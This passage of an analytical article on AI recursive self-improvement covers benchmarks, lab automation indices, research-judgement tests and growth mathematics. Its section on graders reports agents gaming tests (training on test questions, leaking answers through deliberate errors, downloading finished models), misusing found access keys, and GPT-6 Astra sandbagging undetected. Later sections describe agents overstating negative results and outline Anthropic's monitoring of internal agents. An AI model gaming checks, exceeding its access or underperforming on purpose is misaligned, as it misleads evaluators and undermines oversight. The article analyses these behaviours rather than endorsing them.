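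The *Vals RSI Index*, a separate test from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, gives outsiders much more information. Each of its four tasks has a fixed budget of 12 to 30 hours. The results below date from October 2026. Bits per byte measures how much storage a text needs when compressed using a program's predictions, so lower is better in the first two rows.

| Task | Starting point | Reference | Best agent |
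|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.2435 | 1.2505 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Train a small language model | 1.3699 bits per byte | 0.85 | 0.8232 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Improve the scaffold of an AI judge | 50% agreement | 93.6% | 81.46% (GPT-6 Sol) |
| Post-train a model for financial questions | 35.38% | 59.42% | 44.53% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Agents beat the reference only on the training task, where the reference is a result published in 2019. The best entries were fairly similar models of about 85 million weights, built from components that have become standard since then. These results show that agents can combine known methods well within a day, but not that they could have invented those methods, as researchers had to do to advance the field after 2019.

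The agents did much worse at post-training. They had 30 hours, sixteen graphics processors and full internet access to improve a model from the Qwen family. Of the 27 agents that Vals AI tested, only seven raised the model's score, while two left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Claude Fable 5.1 placed fourth without changing the model's weights. It trained two new versions, rejected both because their answers were no better, and submitted the original weights with better instructions.

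The index also makes weak results look better than they are. Vals AI scores results on a logarithmic scale, where the starting point is 0 and the reference is 0.5. GPT-6 Astra raised the model's accuracy from 35.38% to 35.46% and received 0.08. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it to 44.53% and received 0.35. Astra's gain was less than a hundredth the size of Opus's, but its score was almost a quarter as high. Astra's gain is also smaller than the change a single answer would make among the 378 that Vals AI graded (126 questions, three times each), so it is indistinguishable from no gain.

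The scaffold task is the most relevant to carry-over, since a self-improving agent would have to build better agents. Newer models were not reliably better at it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.37%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 (74.31%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (73.98%), and GPT-6 Astra scored 67.80%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra chose a design that did well on the 12 applications available during development but poorly on the 24 held back for the final test. Each model appears to have had only one full attempt, so chance could explain some of these reversals. But on the same index, newer models were generally better at compression and training, where progress is easier to measure as the agent works.

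### Graders that agents can fool

A benchmark needs an automatic grader to be cheap and repeatable, and agents find flaws in graders. bhavsarpratik describes several cases from PostTrainBench. Some agents trained on the test questions, and others downloaded a finished model instead of training one. One used access keys it found in its environment to generate data without permission. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, where agents had a day to build another agent, one built a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the answers.

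According to bhavsarpratik, cheating becomes more frequent and harder to spot as models get stronger. The later agents in Weco's experiment hacked less, but Weco changed the scaffold and kept the same models, so the two findings need not conflict. A scaffold that tests its candidates more carefully can reduce cheating, while a more capable model in the same scaffold can find tricks that a weaker one would miss.

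OpenAI uses another model as a judge to check PostTrainBench Lite attempts for cheating, and gives a reward of 0 to any that cheated. This is a sensible rule, but it means the average score depends on how often a model cheats and is caught, as well as on how good it is at training. Suppose a model averages 0.5 on honest attempts and cheats on a fifth of its attempts. If the judge catches every case, the overall average is 0.4. If the judge misses every case and each earns full marks, the average is 0.6. The score could therefore rise from 0.4 to 0.5 because the next model stopped cheating, or from 0.5 to 0.6 because it started cheating undetected, even if it is no better at training.

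Scores can also be too low. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognizing when it is being tested, and thezvi suspects that it held back in some of the biological evaluations. Nobody has shown a model holding back on the self-improvement tests, but a company that restricts models with high scores has a reason to check for it.

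### From a small test to a large model

Agents do well on these benchmarks partly because they can try so many times. Seven hundred five-minute training runs take about 58 hours on a single chip. A frontier pretraining run can last for months on tens of thousands of chips, so no laboratory can try 700 versions and keep the best. Someone has to decide in advance which small-scale gains will carry over to the full run. Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap on their open safety problem, but the method they found did not transfer cleanly to production models.

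Human researchers also test most of their ideas at small scale, so the benchmarks' use of small models is not a reason to dismiss them. An agent that produces twenty candidates overnight is useful to a person who knows which three to try on a larger model. Benchmarks measure how well an agent produces candidates, but not how well it chooses which ones to try at larger scale.

The starting code also inflates the scores. Test designers supply code with plenty of room for improvement, because otherwise every model would score near zero, whereas experts have usually spent years improving production code. A model that achieves 52× on a test may well find more improvements in production code than its predecessor, but we can't estimate how many from the test score.

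A high score is good evidence that a model can take over tasks with a clear goal, a quick measure of success and many chances to try again. Many jobs inside an AI company fit this description. Carry-over also requires that better models are better at building AI, and that their work makes the next generation better than it would otherwise have been. If each generation scores higher on tasks that really do help to build AI, that is evidence for the first requirement. No test described here measures the second.

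### Frontis-MA1

Frontis-MA1 is an open model with 35 billion weights, trained for machine-learning engineering. Its developers present it as part of a system for research on recursive self-improvement. They trained it to draft a program, improve one, debug one, and combine two into a third. They ran each program to see whether the attempt had worked, and used the result to guide the training. A search program called OpenMLE-Evo then uses the same four operations for hours at a time, much as AlphaEvolve does.

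The developers tested Frontis-MA1 and its base model on MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours per task and a single consumer graphics card. The base model won medals in 39.39% of attempts and Frontis-MA1 in 60.61%. A more elaborate search raised Frontis-MA1's rate to 71.21%, above GPT-5.5 and close to GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages match 26, 40 and 47 medals in 66 attempts, the total expected from three attempts at each of 22 competitions, so the training added about 14 medals.

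The developers removed overlaps between the training data and the benchmarks, and they checked for transfer with a second test, NatureBench Lite. On that test, the base model matched the best known result on 20% of problems by itself and on 50% with the search program. Replacing the base model with the trained one, while keeping the same search program, raised the share to 70%. The search program therefore contributed more to the improvement than the trained weights did.

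For Frontis-MA1, the answer to the target question is a qualified yes. It improved at drafting, debugging and refining machine-learning code, which are skills AI developers need, but the competitions are unrelated to language models. People directed the improvement, since its developers chose the four operations, the training data and the measure of success.

The medals don't measure carry-over. People used their own training method to turn the base model into Frontis-MA1, which then entered competitions but never helped train a successor. The direct test of carry-over for coding agents would work here too, with Frontis-MA1 and its base model each post-training the same third model. The developers have released the weights and the whole system, so other researchers could run this test. The Vals AI results suggest it would be hard, since most of the far larger models tested there made the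 model they were given worse.

The strength of self-improvement can't be measured either, because one round of training gives only one gain, which isn't enough to show a trend. MLE-bench Lite would also be poorly suited to measuring a trend. The score rose 10.6 points, from 60.61% to 71.21%, and fewer than three more gains of that size would bring it to 100%.

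## How much of AI research is directed by AI

Benchmark designers choose the problem and how to score the answer, but in a laboratory somebody has to pick a problem worth solving, design the experiments, interpret the results and decide what goes into the next model. An AI system could do one of these jobs well and the others badly, so the question "who directs the research?" may have a different answer for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, therefore asks anyone who describes self-improvement as autonomous to specify how much people are involved, and where.

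### Two scales of autonomy

Anthropic uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, running from AL0 to AL5. As Mint explains, AI plays no part at AL0. At AL3 it can do large parts of a task, but a person directs it closely. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, work out what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

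A coding assistant that suggests the next few lines falls somewhere between AL0 and AL3, and one that writes whole programs under an engineer's supervision reaches AL3. If the engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run is slow and checks its answer later, that is AL4. Only a fully automated laboratory would be at AL5. The word "leads" is a little misleading for AL4, because although the AI designs and carries out the work, a person has still chosen the problem and can reject the result.

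*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by 35 Chinese researchers, proposes another scale. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes it as five levels of AI that improves itself. A fully automated laboratory that builds its own successors belongs at the top of this scale too. The other two cases are harder to place, because Epoch AI's scale grades who does a piece of work and this one grades how far AI improves itself. A coding assistant is probably at the bottom or off the scale, since a day's work doesn't change its model. A supervised agent could rank higher if it helps to train its successor, but not if it does other work. Meta's agent for advertising models, for example, could rank high on Epoch AI's scale and very low on this one.

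### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies Epoch AI's scale to the company's own work. To build this "R&D Automation Index", Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models rated how much of the work Claude did. Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so at least 64% was at AL3, under close human direction.

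Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A rater with a constant bias toward Claude could inflate the August figure but is unlikely to have produced the whole rise since February. Incomplete records may be a bigger problem. An agent logs nearly everything it does, but two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a bad project may leave no record, so the records probably undercount human judgement.

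AI's share of the work is also an awkward measure of who directs research, because it can rise without people directing any less. If people lead 100 projects and agents add 35 that nobody would otherwise have started, AI leads 35 of 135 projects, or 26%, but people still lead 100. Some of Claude's work at Anthropic, such as the 800 fixes it shipped in April, seems to be extra in this way. The index can't show how much of the 26% replaced human direction.

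Human supervision can also be limited. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checks every action before it happens and blocks about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This safety monitoring is separate from employees' supervision of their own agents, but with so many agents running, employees presumably see the results of most tasks and few of the steps. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, and they should at least be able to tell whether the ratings are fair.

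### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that people can give well-specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition concerns the length of the tasks, and people still direct the research. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is also supposed to work under human supervision.

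The company's researchers have handed a large amount of work to agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organization, whereas before June they had worked less than people did. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. None of this measures how much of the research agents direct, since an agent can work for many hours on a bad idea.

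A second report, from 18 November, has better evidence. OpenAI estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* describes these as tasks completed without human intervention. That would make the measure stricter than the one in OpenAI's September report, where a person had to step in on over half of the successful longer tasks.

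Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian news site ixbt, gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building training and evaluation environments, and 25% for writing code that serves models. Agents are best at noticing or explaining things and much worse at building things that other systems depend on.

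OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could matter a lot. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, and monitoring makes up a fifth of the total. The overall rate is

0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%.

If monitoring grows to half of the total, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents have not improved at any task. But researchers who trust their agents more tend to give them harder work, which would hide some real improvement.

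Even taken at face value, the rates are low compared with benchmark results. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle test tasks of at least 16 hours, while OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. The models and tasks differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same kind of data that automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of real work. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied.

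### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said models helped implement them. Their answers were less clear-cut for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released the same day as the report. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026), they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

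These staff accounts are recollections from people with an interest in the answer. Researchers may want credit for themselves, while their employer benefits if its product seems close to doing research. Ideas that emerge from a long conversation are also hard to attribute to either the researcher or the AI. Still, the accounts are more informative than a count of tokens or lines of code, because they concern what went into a released model. They suggest that AI has begun to contribute ideas in one area, and that people still make most of the important choices.

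Staff complained that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth testing, and that they produce sloppy work that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One pretraining researcher thought people were still better at picking ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

### An unpublished question and six days to answer it

Company data can't settle how good AI's judgement is, because people and agents work on the same projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, separated the agent's work from people's using what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got one question, six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full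 web access, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the ones the original researchers had taken, so they did not fail for lack of initial ideas. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and made no major change of course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

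The agents also received good criticism but could not use it. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers for dozens of rounds, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. Many of the objections matched those human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats, whereas a good researcher would have designed a different experiment. This is a problem of direction, since the agents had identified the evidence as weak but kept the same plan.

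Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all of the same failures, so a poor scaffold is unlikely to explain the result. Newer models might do better than Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and the team plans to test several of its successors on more papers.

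### When the problem is fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a narrower kind of judgement, namely how well a model chooses experiments once somebody has set the problem and the score. The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. This keeps the tested model's coding skill from being mistaken for good judgement. The eight tasks include choosing pretraining data and defending a model against hostile prompts, and each run gets up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

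Twenty-four experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same rules and with the same coding agent. At least two took on each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then computed two measures. The first is

compute multiplier = (compute the expert needs to reach a score) / (compute the model needs to reach it).

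If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The other measure, the performance multiplier, ignores time and compares only the final results:

performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score),

where the naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. Both measures are averages over several runs and all the tasks.

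Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest compute multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that the model chose experiments more efficiently than the best expert on each task. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, without accelerating. At these rates, the compute multiplier grows 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier about 1.8-fold.

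A large compute multiplier and a small performance multiplier can both be right, because research on a fixed problem has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to any researcher's score, human or AI, and an expert scores 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that scores 1.1 after 40 hours must have reached 1.0 after 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is 2 but its performance multiplier is only 1.1. If models started level with the expert and improved by 0.1 every three months, their compute multiplier would rise from 1 to 16 in a year, while their final score would rise from 1.0 to 1.4.

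The compute multiplier is more useful to a laboratory that is short of chips, and doubling it has the same effect as running every experiment twice as fast. But it does not count improvement beyond the expert's best score, which a real discovery requires, and the slower measure tracks that better. The choice of measure affects forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their compute trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that eight small tasks reflect judgement in frontier research and that a trend less than a year old will continue.

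The results of *TasteVal* and the shadow evaluations can be reconciled because the two gave models different kinds of goals. In *TasteVal*, a model gets a score after every experiment, so it always knows whether it is doing better. In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer, and they were bad at it. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem, and it says its tasks were deliberately made easy to verify. Models therefore seem to have reached expert level at choosing experiments when the goal is fixed. Their results on open-ended goals are poor, though that evidence is more limited and slightly older.

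Some tests fall between these two. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes agent runs that start the same way and then diverge, hides everything after the split, and asks a model which direction turned out better. Anthropic has compared models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research session. gentic.news, a minor outlet, reports that the best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The second figure is a real advantage if it holds up, but a person had already chosen the project and taken it that far.

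### Whether a loop with people in it counts

None of this counts as RSI under the narrow definition, which allows no human involvement. An expert named Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says today's systems fall short because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. Yang adds that AI is too unreliable at evaluating its own results, so developers have to check its code line by line.

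Genewein and colleagues use "self" in a purely structural sense, for a process whose output feeds back into it, and reject the premise that there has to be a separate "self". *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to a whole research organization. It argues that most of the possible feedback can occur even if people do a substantial part of the work, as long as they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently.

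Recursive improvement does not require AI to direct the research. Suppose a team of researchers uses each new model to help build the next, while the team's skills and supply of chips stay fixed. If each model lets them build the next one sooner, the speedup must come from the models. This is recursive improvement, even if the researchers approve every decision. Conversely, an agent that tunes the same kernel indefinitely without supervision is fully autonomous, but it improves only that kernel.

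Yang's objections still matter as a description of present systems. If people supply the ideas that make each model better, as OpenAI's staff mostly say they do, those people deserve much of the credit for the next model. Real teams also learn, hire and buy chips between models, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of any speedup comes from the AI.

### How fast people can direct

The argument that human direction caps the speed of AI research is based on the time that directing takes. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to frame each project and an hour to judge its outcome. The researcher can then direct at most four projects in an eight-hour day, even if the agents do everything in between instantly. Judging can take much longer than an hour. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a thorough review took experts days. The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic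 is the same problem on a smaller scale. According to TechRadar, work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct.

But the cap rises as AI improves. If agents reliably discard the nine worst of every ten ideas, the researcher's four projects are the best of forty. If agents also write an accurate summary that cuts framing and judging a project to 15 minutes each, the researcher can direct 16 projects a day, even though AI still hasn't chosen what to pursue. The Decoder reports that Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while people keep control of direction. Even the smaller figure would require the work left to people to shrink to 1%, and Anthropic is far from that if most of its research still needs close direction.

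Smaller gains don't require anything so extreme. If AI made 80% of the work ten times faster and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the work as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer who had only a model from 2024. People can overrate a tool they enjoy using, however. OpenAI's capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year, only slightly faster than Epoch AI's longer-term trend of 14. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR also attributes most of the recent acceleration it estimates at Anthropic to AI assistance, with substantial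 uncertainty.

By the same arithmetic, laboratories have a reason to hand over more of the direction to AI. In the 80% example, making the agents infinitely fast would raise the overall gain only from 3.6 to 5 times. Halving the time people spend on their part, with agent speed unchanged, would raise it to about 5.6. Once agents do most of the engineering quickly, a company gains more by automating some of the judging than by improving the agents that do the engineering. But the people who do the judging are also the most likely to notice that something has gone wrong.

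## When a feedback loop sustains itself: the mathematics

Handing more of the research to AI strengthens the feedback from one model to the next, but a loop can be strong and still level off. Suppose a laboratory makes its research 1% more productive, and the extra research leads to a further gain k times as large. That gain leads to another, again k times as large, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total is

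1% × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = 1% / (1 − k).

If k is 0.1, the total is 1.11%, so the feedback adds almost nothing. If k is 0.9, the total is 10%. When k reaches 1, every round adds another 1% and the total has no limit.

Ordinary automation can therefore lead to further improvements without becoming self-sustaining. If AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training had helped it find another 0.1%, with each later saving a tenth of the one before, Google would have gained about a ninth more than from the first saving alone. A loop's strength is also hard to judge near the threshold, because small changes in k have a large effect on the total there. Raising k from 0.1 to 0.15 increases the total by only about 6%, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it.

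### The standard growth model

The series treats k as given. To work out where it comes from, economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability a laboratory gets from each unit of computing power, and let I be the amount of research going on. Then

growth rate of S = c × I^λ × S^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1 because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S takes the same team about 41% longer than the last, so a laboratory that wants steady progress has to keep hiring.

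Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so I rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of I gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^λ × S^(−β) = S^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as S rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. This condition is usually expressed with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, and growth speeds up only if r is above 1. The ratio is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 1.2, one doubling of effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, which is more than enough to double effort again. In this fully automated case, r plays the same role as k in the series.

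With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about seven and a half years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Swapping the two exponents gives r ≈ 0.83, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last and ten take about 14 years.

These two cases are closer than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. In the first, an infinite number of doublings would take about 15 years in total, so the equation gives infinite efficiency on a definite date. No physical system can reach infinite efficiency, so some limit would stop the process earlier. In the second, progress slows but still reaches a thousandfold gain. If full automation cut the first doubling from a year to a month, that gain would take 14 months.

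### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, derives a similar threshold without assuming that AI does all the research. Its measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people each infected person infects:

reproduction number = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that potential that remains after review, integration, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the formula's value is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

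Suppose a is 0.8, σ is 0.5, and half of the potential gain gets through. The reproduction number is then 0.8. If the model stays the same but the laboratory gets better at checking and using what its agents produce, so that three quarters of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold.

The paper measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. If that cost falls in line with S and no gains are lost, then a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r. The standard model is therefore the special case with no losses, no delay and a constant rate at which ideas get harder to find.

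The result assumes that a single number can describe research capability, that the gains are small, and that conditions change slowly compared with the effect of each gain. Extra staff or chips speed everything up but don't move the threshold, because they accelerate the hardening as much as the feedback. In a real laboratory, though, more chips might also let the laboratory test more of the agents' ideas, which would raise χ. The paper allows for this but leaves it out of the basic model.

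Delay limits how fast the loop can compound gains. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research model, a gain can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. Just above the threshold, growth is so slow at first that outsiders could easily mistake it for ordinary progress.

A loop above the threshold may not stay there. If a research approach has a ceiling, progress gets harder as the field nears it, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. A new architecture can raise the ceiling and start the process again, so the paper allows for several bursts of self-improvement separated by slower periods.

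AI companies also learn from each other. Suppose a 1% gain at one of two identical companies leads to a further 0.7% there and 0.4% at its competitor. Neither company could sustain the loop alone, but the further gains add up to 1.1%, more than the original 1%, so the loop sustains itself across the industry. Researchers who studied only one company could miss this.

In the paper's simulations, a feedback loop speeds up AI progress even without crossing the threshold. In the baseline, which has no feedback, AI reaches human level after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that always stays below the threshold shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. In the most extreme scenario, they are 4.5 and just under 5 years. The inputs are illustrative, so none of these times is a forecast.

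### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio can be estimated from history. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, then

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used the long record of computer chess and reached a central estimate below 1. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, compared how fast efficiency had doubled in several areas of software with the growth in research inputs, and estimated a range of 1 to 4. Davidson later revised the analysis with Thomas Houlden. Their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also considers the initial speedup from automation, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. Ho and Parker Whitfill made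 separate estimates for language models and computer vision.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these figures with a new estimate.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
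| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below it. The estimates also share methods and some data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements would be.

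Tadepalli's own estimate of r is so close to 1 that a small error could put it below 1. It divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07. The efficiency figure is an average of four estimates that differ widely. If efficiency actually grew 2-fold a year, r would be about 0.8, and if it grew 3-fold, r would be about 1.3.

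Another difficulty is that "efficiency" can refer to training a model or to running one. Most of the earlier work measured how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. But the number of AI systems a laboratory can run as researchers depends on how much computing power a finished model uses. Tadepalli relies mainly on running efficiency, using the prices of open-weight models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. This is closer to the quantity in the theory, but the data cover only a few models over a short period.

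All these figures also come from a time when people did most of the research and chips became more plentiful every year. The standard model applies them to AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips. If progress in that period depended on the growing supply of chips, relying on r would be too optimistic.

### Whether experiments would hold the loop back

If experiment compute is essential, a laboratory that gained a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips would have most of them waiting to run experiments.

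*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) treats this objection as a question about the elasticity of substitution (ε), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, ε is 2.

When ε is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, and the condition is still that r exceeds 1. When ε is exactly 1, only the part of r that comes from labour counts. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, an r of 1.2 has the effect of 0.6, and the loop levels off. When ε is below 1, the supply of chips caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then speed up indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find. In that case an unchanging human team could have produced that acceleration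 by itself, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of ε uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. These data give an ε of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power can easily replace each other.

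But the experiments that matter may be those close to the size of the company's best model, and these become more expensive as models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data can support either side of the argument, depending on how one defines an experiment.

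Neither result deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. They warn that this assumption, which in effect keeps the number of large experiments constant, could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the calculation if it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

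Even if ε is below 1, the ceiling may be far away. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, if computing power has weight γ (gamma), unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most

(1/γ)^(ε/(1 − ε)).

With γ at one half, the limit is 2 when ε is 0.5 and 16 when ε is 0.8. Both values rule out an endless explosion, but a sixteenfold increase in research effort could still change the field very quickly.

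AI researchers might also need fewer large experiments. They could design experiments more carefully, and *TasteVal*'s results suggest that the best models already reach an expert's score with less computing power when the problem is fixed. They could also learn more from small experiments. A laboratory that can predict a large model's behaviour from a model one thousandth its size can run a thousand experiments with the computing power that one would otherwise need. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time improvement of this kind doesn't change the conclusion. But if AI kept getting better at such predictions, the effective supply of experiments would grow without new chips.

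This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it at the scale that matters, and researchers still need large experiments to find out which small-scale results also hold at large scale.

### Improvements that only help large models

Final training runs raise a related problem. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the total improvement in models and subtracting the part that increased training compute would explain. This method works if a better algorithm helps small and large models equally.

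According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and others showed in 2025 that pretraining efficiency had improved faster for frontier models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. Over five years, this comes to a gain of about 98-fold for frontier models and 8-fold for small ones. Much of the measured progress therefore depended on companies also training larger models.

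In an extreme version, which Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T according to

C = min(A, T) × T.

If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises C from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 100 leaves C at 100, although the usual formula, C = A × T, predicts 1,000. Under these assumptions, automated researchers could discover much better algorithms but have to wait for a larger data centre to benefit from them.

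This could lower r a great deal. For example, an r of 1.2 calculated from progress of 2.5-fold a year would fall to about 0.5 if progress were 1.5-fold instead. The true figure for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips may not be that low, because the rate for small models isn't the same as the rate at a frontier that has stopped growing.

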